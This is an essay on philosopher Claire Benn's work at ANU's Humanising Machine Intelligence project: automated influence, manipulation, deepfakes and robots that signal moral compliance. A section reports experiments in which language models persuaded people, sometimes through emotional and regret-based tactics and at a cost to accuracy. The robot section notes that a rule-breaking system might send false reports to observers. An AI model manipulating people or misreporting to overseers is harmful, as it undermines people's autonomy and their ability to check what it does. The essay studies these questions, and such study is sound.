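# Claire Benn's work in the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University

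## The project, and Benn's work before, during and after it

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) was a research project at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra that brought together philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists to work out which values AI systems should serve and how to build systems that serve them. Claire Benn, a moral philosopher trained at Cambridge, joined as a research fellow in 2019. Most of Benn's research there was collaborative. Benn wrote a critique of the use of personal data to steer behaviour with Seth Lazar, the philosopher who led the project, and developed a method for robots to show that they follow moral rules with computer scientists. A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a study of whether people lose moral skill when machines decide for them. Benn later moved to the University of Cambridge to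 lead a master's course in AI ethics.

### How HMI began

Accounts of HMI's founding date it to either 2018 or 2019, and both dates have some basis. ANU's Grand Challenges scheme funds researchers from different disciplines to work together on a large problem. On 19 September 2018 four teams pitched for a single award, and HMI's team went first, according to Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a blog post written at the event. Two weeks later ANU's School of Philosophy posted a notice headed *2018 Grand Challenge* (2018). Lazar's CV, on the website of the later research group MINT Lab, lists Lazar as the project's leader from 2018 to 2021.

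In a 2020 call for PhD students, ANU described HMI as "established in 2019", and it gives the same year for the project's formation on HMI's *News* page. The public launch was on 9 August 2019, when ANU's vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, opened the project and the philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the keynote. HMI probably won its funding in late 2018 and started work in 2019.

At the launch, ANU promised more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. By August 2020 the team had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three PhD students. Lazar's term as director ended in 2021, and by April 2023 the role had passed to Lexing Xie, a computer scientist who studies how attention moves around online. A UT Austin talk notice from that month, *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), lists Xie as director and puts HMI's membership at more than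 40. The project held an anniversary workshop in December 2023.

### Whose values?

ANU announced HMI as a project to design AI around "Australian values". Australians disagree about a great deal, so the phrase raises the question of whose values these would be.

At the launch, Lazar argued that AI cannot be morally neutral, because every such system has a picture of the world drawn from data that people selected, and a set of goals that people gave it. The only open question is which values go in. Lazar granted that Australia, like any society, is full of moral disagreement, but said that democracies have ways of settling it, including voting, public discussion, press scrutiny and review. Lazar thought machine intelligence should go through the same process: "the values we build in should be democratically legitimate."

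This requires people to agree on the procedure rather than the values. It rules out a company's engineers or a committee of philosophers simply choosing for everyone else. It is less helpful to a designer who needs an answer before the public has debated the matter, or who faces a majority that wants something unjust. HMI's 2020 description of its research did address the unjust majority, by separating two standards. Those who hold power use it justly if they do the right things with it, but legitimately only if they also respond appropriately to the will of the people they govern. Popular support alone would therefore not make their use of power legitimate.

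The same document left open the harder question of whether designers who put moral considerations into a machine should aim at the moral truth or give weight to the fact that people disagree and may be wrong. At the launch, Lazar leaned towards the latter. The project did not treat the question as settled, and its call for students even referred to advancing "values that we all endorse", which is hard to reconcile with widespread moral disagreement in the country.

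### Three stages and four themes

HMI planned its research in three stages. Researchers would first identify the risks and opportunities that existing systems bring, then answer the foundational questions that stand in the way of building shared values into machines, and finally design technologies and institutions to realise those values. The plan included institutions because HMI studied sociotechnical systems, which are technologies together with the people, institutions and rules around them. Even a fair algorithm would not have met the project's aims if an unaccountable agency used it.

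The theme of personalisation shows how the stages fit together. It covers product recommendations, targeted advertisements, newsfeeds and prices that a company adjusts to each user. HMI researchers began with the facts, studying how YouTube's recommender system works and funnels people towards more extreme political views, and whether consumer law can cope with behavioural advertising. They then turned to foundational questions, asking how algorithms could distribute attention fairly, given its real consequences for those who get it or miss out. For the design stage, HMI planned to work with companies, for example on whether and how an insurer may tailor its prices. Benn and Lazar's paper on influence, which deals with advertising and recommender systems, falls under this theme.

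A second theme, governance, concerned the power states and companies exercise through data and AI. HMI researchers asked whether automated public-sector decisions comply with existing public law, and when the people affected have a moral claim to an explanation. This theme produced the project's most direct policy work. The legal scholar Will Bateman wrote HMI papers on auditing government use of AI and on a model law for registering algorithmic decision systems, and the project made a joint submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission.

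Under the heading of algorithmic ethics, HMI studied machines that act without a human making each decision, such as care robots and autonomous vehicles. One difficulty was philosophical. AI planning software uses a mathematical theory to choose whole sequences of actions under uncertainty, but moral philosophy had no equivalent; in ANU's words, there was "at present no sequential moral decision theory". Another was that a planning program can use a moral constraint only if someone has written it in a form that the program can process and that keeps the computation manageable. Benn's work on robots starts from these problems.

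The last theme, human-AI interaction, began from the observation that a system could be morally perfect in isolation and still do harm, because people react to machines in predictable ways. They bring biases and prejudices to the system, and working with it changes them. HMI wanted systems that help people act better, rather than systems that make better decisions for them. According to ANU's *Public Talk* page, Vallor had argued for much the same thing in the launch lecture, saying that technology should strengthen people's ability to act as moral agents and should not do their moral reasoning for them. The project's plans for this theme contain the starting points of two strands of Benn's research. One is the question of whether there is such a thing as moral skill that reliance on machines could weaken. The other is the suggestion that a machine should do the right thing and also assure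 people that it is doing so.

### Benn before HMI

Benn took three degrees at Cambridge, ending in 2014 with a doctorate on supererogatory acts. These are good acts that go beyond what duty requires, such as giving blood or rescuing a stranger at serious risk to oneself. They pose a problem for moral theory because if an act is the best thing a person could do, it seems that the person ought to do it, and then it is no longer optional. Benn's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes research into what conditions an act must meet to count as supererogatory and what an ethical theory gains by including the category.

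Benn's published work centred on supererogation. A CV that Benn drew up while at ANU lists seven journal articles, published or forthcoming, all on that subject. The title of *Supererogation and Sequence*, written with Adam Bales, points to an old puzzle about why a person who never gives to charity seems to have gone wrong, even though nobody has to give on any particular day. Benn presented that work at an ANU event on ethics and risk in 2018, a year before joining HMI.

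Benn worked on technology alongside other topics, mostly in talks, chapters and drafts. From 2014 to 2019 Benn was a postdoctoral fellow at the Polonsky Academy, part of the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute. There Benn helped run an interview project on how real virtual reality felt to people, and gave talks on virtual reality as an "empathy machine", a device that lets people feel what another person's life is like. Benn also taught a course on the ethics of technology at the Hebrew University.

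Benn had also been speaking since 2015 about virtual and doctored sexual images of children, asking what makes them wrong when no child took part in the scene they show. By May 2018 *The Journal of Social Philosophy* had asked for a revised version of a paper on the question, and Benn submitted the revision that October.

By 2018, the year HMI was competing for its funding, Benn was also working on the ethics of robots. That year Benn organised a summer school in Jerusalem on new kinds of agents, spoke there on "Artificial Agents and Slave Ethics", and gave a separate talk called "Ethics for Robots" at the Hebrew University. A draft from the same period, *Artificial Moral Agents, Slave Ethics and Supererogation*, connected artificial agents with supererogation, the subject of Benn's doctorate.

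### At HMI

Benn held the John Vincent Fellowship at HMI from 2019. That year ANU ran a course called The Moral and Political Philosophy of AI for honours students and final-year undergraduates. Benn's CV lists Benn as its facilitator, but as "instructor of record" for two earlier courses in Jerusalem, so someone else may have been formally in charge of the ANU course. ANU reported that Benn and Jenny Davis also gave an interactive guest lecture to students of science and public policy. Lazar and Benn discussed moral skill on national radio.

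HMI met every week, alternating between a public seminar called Data, AI and Society and meetings where working groups on the four themes discussed research in progress. Larger events included a two-day workshop on morality and machine intelligence in August 2019, though Benn was not among the ten speakers on the programme in MINT Lab's *designing moral machine intelligence*.

Benn had a more visible part in a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*, *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, which Benn edited with Lazar, Todd Karhu of King's College London and Pamela Robinson, another HMI fellow. Normative theory is the part of philosophy that asks what people ought to do and how societies ought to be arranged. The four editors held that people working on AI ethics must develop normative theory as well as apply it. AI systems have different capacities and constraints from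 human beings, so theories made for human beings need revision, and trying to build such systems raises questions that would not otherwise have occurred to anyone. The editors wanted papers that made "first-order progress", meaning progress on the philosophical questions themselves. The theory of moral choice over time that HMI lacked is a fair example of the gaps they had in mind.

The collection has ten articles. One of them, Linda Eggert's *Autonomised harming* from July 2023, is about harm that people leave to autonomous machines. Eight were out by March 2024, when Lazar (2024) announced in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies* that the issue was live. On the same day Lazar announced another paper in the journal, written with Nick Schuster, on algorithmic recommendation and moral skill. It concerns attention. A person has to notice what matters morally before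 judging it well, and recommender systems affect what people notice.

### Cambridge

Benn is now an assistant professor at Cambridge and, according to the PhilPeople profile, leads a new master's course, the MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. That profile and a short biography from the Faraday Institute both put the move directly after HMI, but neither gives a date. The editors' biographies for the special issue, which mention a lecture that Lazar gave in 2023, still place Benn at ANU, but the course had students in the academic year 2023–24, so Benn probably moved in 2022 or 2023.

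The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, runs the MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms as a nine-month, full-time course. Students write two essays and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words. According to the course's website, they can choose topics ranging from regulation and the measurement of AI systems to whether a digital mind could have moral status.

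In the profile, Benn describes a two-part approach to AI ethics. One part uses the puzzles that new technology raises to make foundational contributions to normative theory. The other turns what philosophers learn from this into concrete suggestions for designing and deploying more ethical systems, in both policy and industry. Benn's biography for the special issue uses nearly the same words, so this description dates back at least to the HMI years. Lazar's projects are often labelled "normative philosophy of computing", for instance in SCAI's speaker biography, *Seth LAZAR* (2023). Benn's profile names ethics and the philosophy of technology instead.

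Benn (2025) returns to doctored images in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, asking what complaint people have when someone uses AI to put their likeness into pornography. Objections based on abuse during production do not apply, because the scene never took place, and objections based on the effects of pornography concern viewers or third parties. Privacy does not explain the wrong either, because the original photograph may have been public and a fabricated scene reveals nothing about anyone's actual life. Benn argues that making pornography of people requires their consent, and that an image can be "of us" in two ways. It can look like us, or it can have a material connection to us because its maker started from a photograph of us. Doctoring need not break either link. Victorian studios already retouched their portraits, and a phone can now apply a filter before anyone takes the picture,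 so there is no sharp line between photograph and doctored image at which the need for consent could end. Benn concedes that the material connection can become too weak to require consent, as it perhaps does with a single pixel of skin colour, but leaves open where the limit lies. This is a large gap, because image generators learn from the photographs of vast numbers of people. The notes thank the journal's reviewers and do not mention HMI. The journal's web page lists Benn at ANU, but the typeset article gives Cambridge.

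## Benn and Lazar on what is wrong with automated influence

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the main paper they wrote together at HMI, Benn and Lazar ask what is objectionable about using personal data to steer people. The paper was part of the project's personalisation theme. The usual complaints concern privacy, exploitation and manipulation. Benn and Lazar think all three are fairly weak as one user's complaint against one company, but much stronger as complaints about the system as a whole. Consent is much less important in this paper than in Benn's later argument about deepfakes, where it is central.

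Benn and Lazar define Automated Influence as the use of AI to gather and analyse people's data and then target interventions meant to shape their behaviour. Targeted advertisements are the obvious case, but recommendations, newsfeeds and search results count too. A company can use the data to choose its audience, separating people it might persuade from those who would buy anyway and those an advertisement would put off. It can also tailor the message by guessing which kind of appeal works on each person. They do not condemn all of this, because the internet is too large to use without some filtering and advertising pays for services that are free to use.

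### Two ways to criticise a practice

An interactional critique concerns what particular agents do to particular people, and rests on those people's self-authenticating claims. A claim is a fact about a person that can give other people duties, and a self-authenticating claim is enough by itself to do so. Benn and Lazar's example is the campaign against slavery. Abolitionists needed allies to win, but the claims of enslaved people did not depend on anyone's agreement.

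A structural critique looks at the social arrangements that many interactions together produce, including who ends up with power, knowledge and resources. Nobody has a self-authenticating claim to a particular distribution of these, so a society has to decide together which it wants. Benn and Lazar compare this to a campaign for national self-determination, where winning people over is part of what makes the cause worthwhile. Structural critique can overlap with critique based on individual claims, since it can show that a social structure leads to violations of those claims.

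### Privacy and the limits of consent

Suppose a company knows the music, podcast and browsing habits of many people, and also knows their sexuality. It trains a model on this data and learns that people with a certain combination of habits are more likely to have a particular sexuality. Another user has revealed only these habits, and each piece of that data is harmless on its own. The company uses the model to infer the user's sexuality and targets them accordingly.

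The natural complaint is that P, Q and R belong to the user, who should have sole control over them. Benn and Lazar doubt this. A record of someone's visit to a website is about the visitor, but it is also about the website, and both had a part in producing it. They consider tying control to the sensitive inference instead:

- If users control only the data *necessary* for inferring S, they control almost nothing, because many different combinations of data in a large dataset reveal the same fact.
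- If users control any data in a set *sufficient* for inferring S, they control far too much, including data about the other people whose records trained the model.
- If users control only the part of that sufficient set that is exclusively about them, little is left, since most data also concerns a spouse, a correspondent or the service itself.

Benn and Lazar also deny that merely inferring S from facts one legitimately knows is wrong, though acting on the inference may be. This is easier to accept when a friend guesses correctly than when a company makes the same guess about millions of people and stores the results. But the difference is one of scale and power, which they think are the real grounds for objection.

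Even if users had a strong claim to control their data, they could waive it by agreeing to a company's terms. Benn and Lazar argue that this agreement often has no moral force. A user has three options: (A) use the service and share behavioural data, perhaps for a small reward; (B) use it and share only what nobody can withhold, such as browser details and an IP address; or (C) stay away. A model may need training data from only a fifth of the population, so if 20 users in 100 choose A, the company can train its model on their data and apply it to the other 80. Someone who chooses B then loses the reward and gains almost no privacy. The only real alternative to A is C, and few people can do without the internet. Benn and Lazar assume that consent has no moral force without a reasonable alternative, so here it does not make the company's conduct permissible.

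The example works only if the fifth of people who share their data resemble everyone else, and if the data that nobody can withhold is informative enough for the model to work. Where browser details reveal little about a person, option B still offers some protection.

The paper appeared in a special issue that Lazar co-edited. In another article there, Wolmarans and Voorhoeve propose a replacement for consent. According to the editors' introduction, *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar 2022), their test is whether people had valuable enough opportunities to choose and to avoid harm, given their differing abilities to decide and the effects on third parties. That test could show directly that the three-option case is wrong, because B is an opportunity of almost no value.

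The structural objection is that the business model gives companies a constant incentive to record more of life, through doorbells, speakers and televisions as well as browsers, because any data might improve a prediction. Benn and Lazar think this violates an individual claim after all. It would be wrong to cut a little of a sleeping person's hair for someone else's benefit, even if the sleeper never noticed, because people have authority over their own bodies. People have similar authority over whether others may observe them, and they lose it once someone could combine all the recordings into a full picture of their lives, even if nobody does.

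Surveillance also makes a society less free and less equal. Police can obtain doorbell footage, and Uber's founder used to show off "God View", a display of every user's location. Benn and Lazar admit that Automated Influence could exist without ubiquitous surveillance. A law that removed the incentive to record everything would therefore answer this objection while leaving recommendations and search in place.

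### Exploitation and the jigsaw

Benn and Lazar define exploitation as using a large imbalance of knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other party would refuse on a more equal footing. A collector who buys a masterpiece cheaply from an owner who doesn't know its value is a clear case. They think a better comparison for personal data is a priceless jigsaw puzzle whose pieces belong to millions of people. There are many copies of each piece, so no single seller has much to bargain with, and the collector must spend heavily to assemble a set. One person's data is likewise worth almost nothing, and free email or search in return for it does not look like a bad deal.

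As a group, though, users are indispensable. Their data produces a cooperative surplus, meaning benefits that people can only create together, and the technology companies decide how to divide it. Benn and Lazar consider money the least important part of this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they say, executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected governments, decided how to weigh privacy against public health in the use of location data. Adapting a phrase from Julie Cohen, they say that companies control the "means of prediction", which are the data, models and platforms that turn behaviour into forecasts. Companies can also act in a coordinated way, while users each see a personalised feed and are told that privacy is a matter of individual choice, which makes it harder for users to bargain as a group.

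This collective version fits the definition of exploitation less well than Benn and Lazar suggest. The definition requires an agreement, yet they say that users accepted the terms "by accident and without coordination". A group that never deliberated has not agreed in the ordinary sense. The complaint that companies take an unfair share of what users help to create is still good, whether or not taking that share is exploitation.

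### Stochastic manipulation

Benn and Lazar say that manipulation undermines a person's ability to choose in line with their own goals, for instance by preying on emotions or biases. It need not be secret, since many biases work even on people who know about them. It is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a worse choice. They consider online advertising fairly minor on both counts, because the research they cite found small effects on individuals, most purchases are trivial, and people are harder to sway when more is at stake. Repetition does not change this much because, unlike rolls of a die, the exposures are not independent.

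Benn and Lazar use the term stochastic manipulation for influence that is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but measurably shifts a group's. In an invented election, candidate X leads candidate Y by 502,000 votes to 498,000. Y's campaign sends targeted messages to 300,000 of X's supporters, each of whom has a 1 per cent chance of switching. About 3,000 people switch, and Y wins by 501,000 to 499,000. If the recipients respond independently, Y can be practically sure of winning.

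Benn and Lazar worry most that a few people could have this power over a population. They add that the influence does damage even when it fails, because people who suspect that their fellow citizens are under someone's control stop debating with them in good faith. Only the companies know how well the influence works. Benn and Lazar think the worst manipulation online comes from other people, and that recommendation algorithms send users to them because lies and outrage hold attention.

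Benn and Lazar also argue that an attempt to influence people wrongs each of them less if it is unlikely to work. Suppose Ann falls for a method that nearly always works. Bob is one of the few people moved by a method that rarely works, and Carla gets the same messages as Bob but ignores them. Only luck separates Bob from Carla, so they say that Carla's complaint cannot be much weaker than Bob's. If Bob's complaint were as strong as Ann's, Carla's would be nearly as strong as Ann's too. That is absurd, so Bob's complaint must be weaker than Ann's.

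The argument is valid, but its first step is doubtful. By Benn and Lazar's own account, part of the wrong of manipulation is the loss of autonomy, and Bob suffered that loss while Carla did not. A pedestrian hit by a reckless driver has a far stronger complaint than one the driver narrowly missed. If Bob's complaint is likewise much stronger than Carla's, it can equal Ann's without any absurd result. The other part of the wrong is disrespect, which they think is milder when success is unlikely. But in the invented election, Y's campaign knows it will manipulate about 3,000 people, even though the odds are low for any one recipient.

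The odds of being manipulated also differ from person to person. Thomas Christiano (2022), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, describes similar mass manipulation, which may work on only a fraction of its targets, but connects it to inequality. Whether a message manipulates someone depends partly on what they know. Managers and lawyers learn about law and politics through their jobs, and then from friends in similar jobs. Someone whose work consists of following orders gets much less of this free information. Wealthier people also pay for most political messaging. If the average risk is 1 per cent, the risk for the least informed could therefore be much higher, and by Benn and Lazar's own standard they would have a stronger individual complaint.

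### Are the effects still small?

The assumption that targeted influence barely affects individuals was reasonable for the advertising of 2021 but does not hold for conversations with AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The strongest commercial models shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. For one of these models, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with larger effects on candidate preference than video advertisements usually have. Participants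 knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

Benn and Lazar's definition concerns behaviour, and a shift in opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions to test whether talking to an AI leads people to act. Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes and could then sign a petition on a separate website with their name and email address. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group that chatted about something non-political. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher. Where such influence is manipulative, Benn and Lazar's reasoning implies that each person has a much stronger complaint than the two allowed.

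The results have important limits, since the participants were paid to take part and signing a petition takes little effort. The AI also increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. The researchers suspect that a would-be persuader's main obstacle is getting people to engage at all. That supports Benn and Lazar's structural worry, since they thought the big platforms owed their advertising success mainly to their hold on people's attention.

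The results fit less well with Benn and Lazar's focus on personal data. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about each person's views or background increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Supplying many facts and claims worked better, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, likewise describes personalisation's effect on persuasion as small compared with the effects of model size, training and prompting. A chatbot that persuades strangers without using their data falls outside the definition of Automated Influence, though it gives its owner the same kind of power.

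It is too early to conclude that personal data hardly matters. The 0.43-point figure is for opinions, and in the petition experiments the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Data can also help a campaign choose its audience, even if it does little to improve the message. That would be useful if conversations with AI mainly mobilise sympathisers, because the campaign would need to know who they are.

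Some of this persuasion may not be manipulation, since giving someone accurate and relevant facts respects their ability to decide. But the petition experiments also included tactics such as stirring emotions and prompting people to imagine future regret, which come closer to Benn and Lazar's definition of manipulation. All eight tactics worked, and the one that relied on information about the issue produced the fewest signatures.

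### Value collapse

In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (2024), the philosopher Dylan White agrees that most targeted advertising fails, but thinks that counting clicks and purchases misses the main harm. White also rejects the popular idea that platforms take control of people's attention. White's alternative draws on C. Thi Nguyen's work on how simple measures replace richer values. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to become healthier starts to care about the step count instead, and someone who joins a social network to make friends starts to care about followers. Their values then "collapse", because they stop paying attention to anything outside the measure, including experiences that would show them what it leaves out.

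White uses stochastic manipulation to extend this to advertising. An advertisement that sells few shoes may still lead people across a population to think that being cool means wearing a certain brand. If White is right, Benn and Lazar underestimated the harm to individuals because they looked mainly at whether the influence achieved its immediate aim. But the evidence is thin. White relies partly on a laboratory experiment in which a colour that people had learned to associate with money later distracted them from a search task, and admits that this is very different from life online. A step counter can also narrow someone's idea of health without targeting them with anything, so some of the harm may come from the measures themselves.

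### A crisis of legitimacy

Benn and Lazar see the same pattern behind all their structural objections, in which millions of people's separate choices produce an arrangement that nobody chose. The standard remedy is an authority that can hold everyone to common rules, but Benn and Lazar cannot find a suitable one. If platforms manage users' privacy settings for them, they restrict other companies' access to the data and keep their own. If they promote accurate content over engaging content, they decide what people ought to believe. Governments already have great power over their citizens, control only their own territory, and have a poor record of regulating technology. Breaking up the largest companies could start a race to the bottom among the smaller ones. Benn and Lazar call this a crisis of legitimacy, because solving the problems requires more power and nobody has a rightful claim to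 it.

The impasse may be less complete than they suggest. Christiano proposes requiring platforms to show users a range of opinion, which does depend on the platforms. But Christiano also recommends better schools in poor neighbourhoods, stronger unions or worker participation in running firms, and public vouchers that citizens could give to associations representing their interests. A government would have to introduce these measures, but they would spread power more widely. There is some evidence for the approach, since union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs. But it would work slowly, and it is unclear how far such knowledge protects anyone from a persuasive chatbot.

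The paper is more useful to designers as a warning than as a guide. HMI planned for its research to end in better technologies and institutions, whereas Benn and Lazar leave the search for solutions to political philosophers and other citizens. Designers can learn from them that a privacy feature may strengthen the company that runs it, and that a better consent form will not help much when refusing makes no difference. Their objections also point to two things worth building, though Benn and Lazar do not present them as proposals. One is a system that keeps different records of a person's life separate, since they consider surveillance less serious when nobody can combine the records. The other is a way for outsiders to measure how much a platform influences its users. Researchers could run the chatbot experiments themselves, but for newsfeeds and recommendations they still depend largely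 on what the companies choose to share.

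## Robots that show they are following moral rules

Suppose a care robot is not allowed to enter residents' bedrooms without permission. A nurse watching camera footage sees it turn into a corridor that has no camera and come back a few minutes later with clean towels. It may have gone to the linen cupboard, or it may have taken the towels from someone's room. Even if the robot did nothing wrong, the nurse cannot tell from the footage.

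At HMI, Benn worked with two ANU computer scientists, Alban Grastien and Sylvie Thiébaux, on robots that show they are following moral rules. In *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions* (2021), Benn and Grastien argue for a general constraint on how robots behave. In *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance* (2021), Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux show how planning software can find courses of action that meet such a constraint. They expect a loss of trust, inefficiency, and unnecessary and sometimes dangerous interference when observers cannot tell whether a robot is behaving properly. The research combined two of HMI's themes, algorithmic ethics and human-AI interaction.

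### Understanding and commitment

Benn and Grastien argue that a robot should convey both that it understands the moral rules and that it is committed to following them. Neither is enough alone, since a robot could store the bedroom rule correctly and still break it whenever that saved time. Another robot could be set to obey every rule it has but misidentify which rooms are bedrooms.

If the robot announced that it would stay out of bedrooms, that would be some evidence that it understood the rule but weak evidence that it was committed to following it, because a robot that was going to break the rule could make the same announcement. Benn and Grastien hold that a robot sometimes has to show its understanding and commitment through its behaviour. Their constraint is, roughly, that a robot should avoid behaviour that could appear impermissible, even if it is permissible. The care robot should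 therefore fetch towels from a cupboard that the camera covers, even if that cupboard is further away.

Taken literally, this constraint would rule out almost all behaviour, since a suspicious enough observer can find a guilty explanation for anything the robot does. Benn and Grastien therefore show how to adjust the constraint for preferences, probabilities and attitudes to risk. For instance, if the nurse knows that the robot prefers short routes, the nurse can dismiss an explanation in which it first wandered round the building. If the nurse can estimate how likely each explanation is, the robot only needs to keep the probability of a violation low. The acceptable probability depends on what is at stake, so a care home might tolerate more doubt about an empty bedroom than about a medicine trolley.

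Under the constraint, a robot should avoid some acts that break no other rule. This fits Benn's long-standing interest in acts that are neither impermissible nor required, which began with supererogatory acts.

### A test for ambiguity

A permissible plan is a sequence of actions that breaks none of the moral constraints set for the agent. A permissible plan is acceptable if an observer who sees only part of it can recognise that it is permissible. Compliance signalling means choosing acceptable plans because observers can recognise them as permissible.

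Planning software needs a more exact definition, and Grastien and colleagues base theirs on cost, which could be distance, time or fuel. Let πp be the cheapest permissible plan that produces a given set of observations, and πi the cheapest impermissible plan that produces the same ones. Then πp is acceptable if

cost(πi) − cost(πp) ≥ δ

where δ is a chosen threshold. The observer can reason that a robot that had broken the rule would have gone to at least δ of extra trouble to do so, and can conclude that it probably complied.

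The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the cheapest permissible plan, πp.
2. Compute the cheapest impermissible plan that matches its observations, πi.
3. If πi costs at least δ more than πp, return πp.
4. Otherwise, forbid this observation and start again.

An "observation" here is everything the observer receives over the whole plan, such as a complete sequence of messages. Step 4 discards every plan that produces the same observation as πp, but never an acceptable one. Any other permissible plan with that observation costs at least as much as πp, while the lowest-cost matching violation stays the same, so the gap cannot be larger. Since the software tries permissible plans in order of increasing cost, the first one to pass is also the lowest-cost acceptable plan.

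The loop may never end if no plan passes. A robot that can send any number of messages can always produce another observation to test.

### The delivery truck

In Grastien and colleagues' example, a truck must deliver a package from its depot, D, to a destination, T, and return at the lowest cost. It may cross C only when empty. It can send messages from B1, B2 and B3, at a cost of 0.1 per message. Each message gives the truck's location but not the time or its direction of travel. The observer receives the messages in order, after the truck has returned.

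The road costs here are invented, and so is the rule that the truck can send only one message from each point per trip. Driving between D and T costs 4 through C, 6 through B1, and 8 by a long road through B2 and B3 (3 from D to B2, 2 from B2 to B3, and 3 from B3 to T). The cheapest plan crosses C in both directions and costs 8, but it is impermissible. The cheapest permissible plan goes out through B1 and returns empty through C, at a cost of 10.

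| Round | Messages | Cheapest permissible plan | Cheapest impermissible match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Out through B1, back through C: 10 | Through C both ways: 8 | −2 |
| 2 | B1 | Out through B1, back through C: 10.1 | Out through C, back through B1: 10.1 | 0 |
| 3 | B2 | Out by the long road, back through C: 12.1 | Out through C, back by the long road: 12.1 | 0 |
| 4 | B3 | Out by the long road, back through C: 12.1 | Out through C, back by the long road: 12.1 | 0 |
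| 5 | B2, then B3 | Out by the long road, back through C: 12.2 | Out through C, back by the long road, doubling back between B3 and B2: 16.2 | 4 |

If δ is 3, the software rejects the first four plans and returns the fifth. It takes two messages to show the truck's direction, because the truck could have sent a single message on the way out or on the way back. A truck that carried the package across C and came home by the long road would reach B3 before B2, so to send the messages in the right order it would have to drive the stretch between them two extra times. Grastien and colleagues call a violation like this irrational.

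### How hard the problem is

Grastien and colleagues show that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard. In the worst case, the memory a computer needs grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description, so no algorithm can make all cases practical. Ordinary planning is also difficult, but it needs only a moderate amount of memory, even when it takes a very long time. Compliance signalling is harder because the software must find a plan and also rule out every easy violation that would look the same.

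Many real cases could still be easy. Grastien and colleagues also ran experiments on computation time, but they describe the results as preliminary and discuss possible improvements. The truck example shows one source of delay. Without the one-message rule, the software would have to reject one message from B1, then two, and so on up to about 20, because an extra message counts far less against a plan than the long road does. Each round would require solving two more planning problems.

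### What the observer must know and assume

The signal works only if the observer knows the rule, the map and the costs. Someone who has never heard of the rule about C cannot learn from the messages whether the truck obeyed it. An observer who is wrong about the costs can also misread the messages. The gap of 4 in the example is twice the distance between B2 and B3. If the observer thinks the points are only 0.5 apart, the gap appears to be 1, and a plan that the software classed as acceptable looks ambiguous. The messages must also be truthful. Software that would break the rule might also send false locations, so it would be safer to rely on roadside sensors than on the truck's own reports.

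The test also assumes that a violator would minimise cost. That is sensible if the danger is a robot taking a forbidden shortcut, but less so if someone wants the package to pass through C, perhaps to copy the documents inside. If that were worth 5 to the truck's operator, an extra cost of 4 would not prevent it. The threshold δ therefore has to be larger than what a violator could gain.

A robot that usually minimises cost may sometimes waste effort. One standard way to allow for this is to treat a plan's probability as proportional to e^(−β × cost), where a higher β means a more reliably efficient robot. With a gap of 4, the permissible plan is about 55 times as likely as the lowest-cost matching violation if β is 1, but less than three times as likely if β is 0.25. Many other violations may have slightly higher costs, and their probabilities add up. To choose a sensible δ, a designer needs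 some idea of how efficient observers expect the robot to be.

### Signalling to people who suspect the worst

In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) consider a different kind of uncertainty, in which the observer can watch the robot but does not know its goal. They represent the rules as "normative contracts", each forbidding a particular action in a particular situation. Their violator is an agent whose sole purpose is to break these rules, whereas Grastien and colleagues consider one that breaks a rule only when that is the most efficient option.

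Rani and colleagues propose two strategies. In preemptive commitment, the robot moves as quickly as it can into a situation from which it can no longer break any rule. A cleaning robot might lock the door to the room where the valuables are. This strategy is impossible in environments where the robot can always get back to a place where it could break a rule. In legible avoidance, the robot chooses the actions that would be least useful to a rule-breaker, while still doing its own job well enough. It might keep well away from the valuables even if that makes its route longer.

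The 2021 method of Grastien and colleagues sets how clear a plan must be and then looks for the most efficient plan that meets that standard. In legible avoidance, Rani and colleagues instead set how well the robot must do its task and then make its behaviour as clear as possible. Their computations were manageable, but only on small simulated grids of at most 14 by 8 squares. Preemptive commitment took less than 0.05 seconds to compute, and legible avoidance took between about 0.14 and 24 seconds. The slowest case was a 6-by-6 grid, so grid size alone does not determine the difficulty.

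Rani and colleagues also asked 30 participants to protect a valuable item while watching simulated robots that an unknown person had deployed. Each participant saw one robot that took the most efficient route, one that used preemptive commitment and one that used legible avoidance. Participants rated how much each robot seemed to be trying to harm the item on a seven-point scale. The robot that used legible avoidance averaged 1.4, while the other two each averaged about 2.4. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the three.

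Participants could also stop a robot. Eight of the 30 stopped the one that used preemptive commitment, while four stopped the efficient robot and two stopped the one that used legible avoidance. Rani and colleagues suggest this was because the committing robot came closer to the valuable item on its way to make a violation impossible. This supports Benn and Grastien's constraint, since behaviour meant to reassure people can look like the start of a violation. But the study was small, and the participants had nothing of their own at risk.

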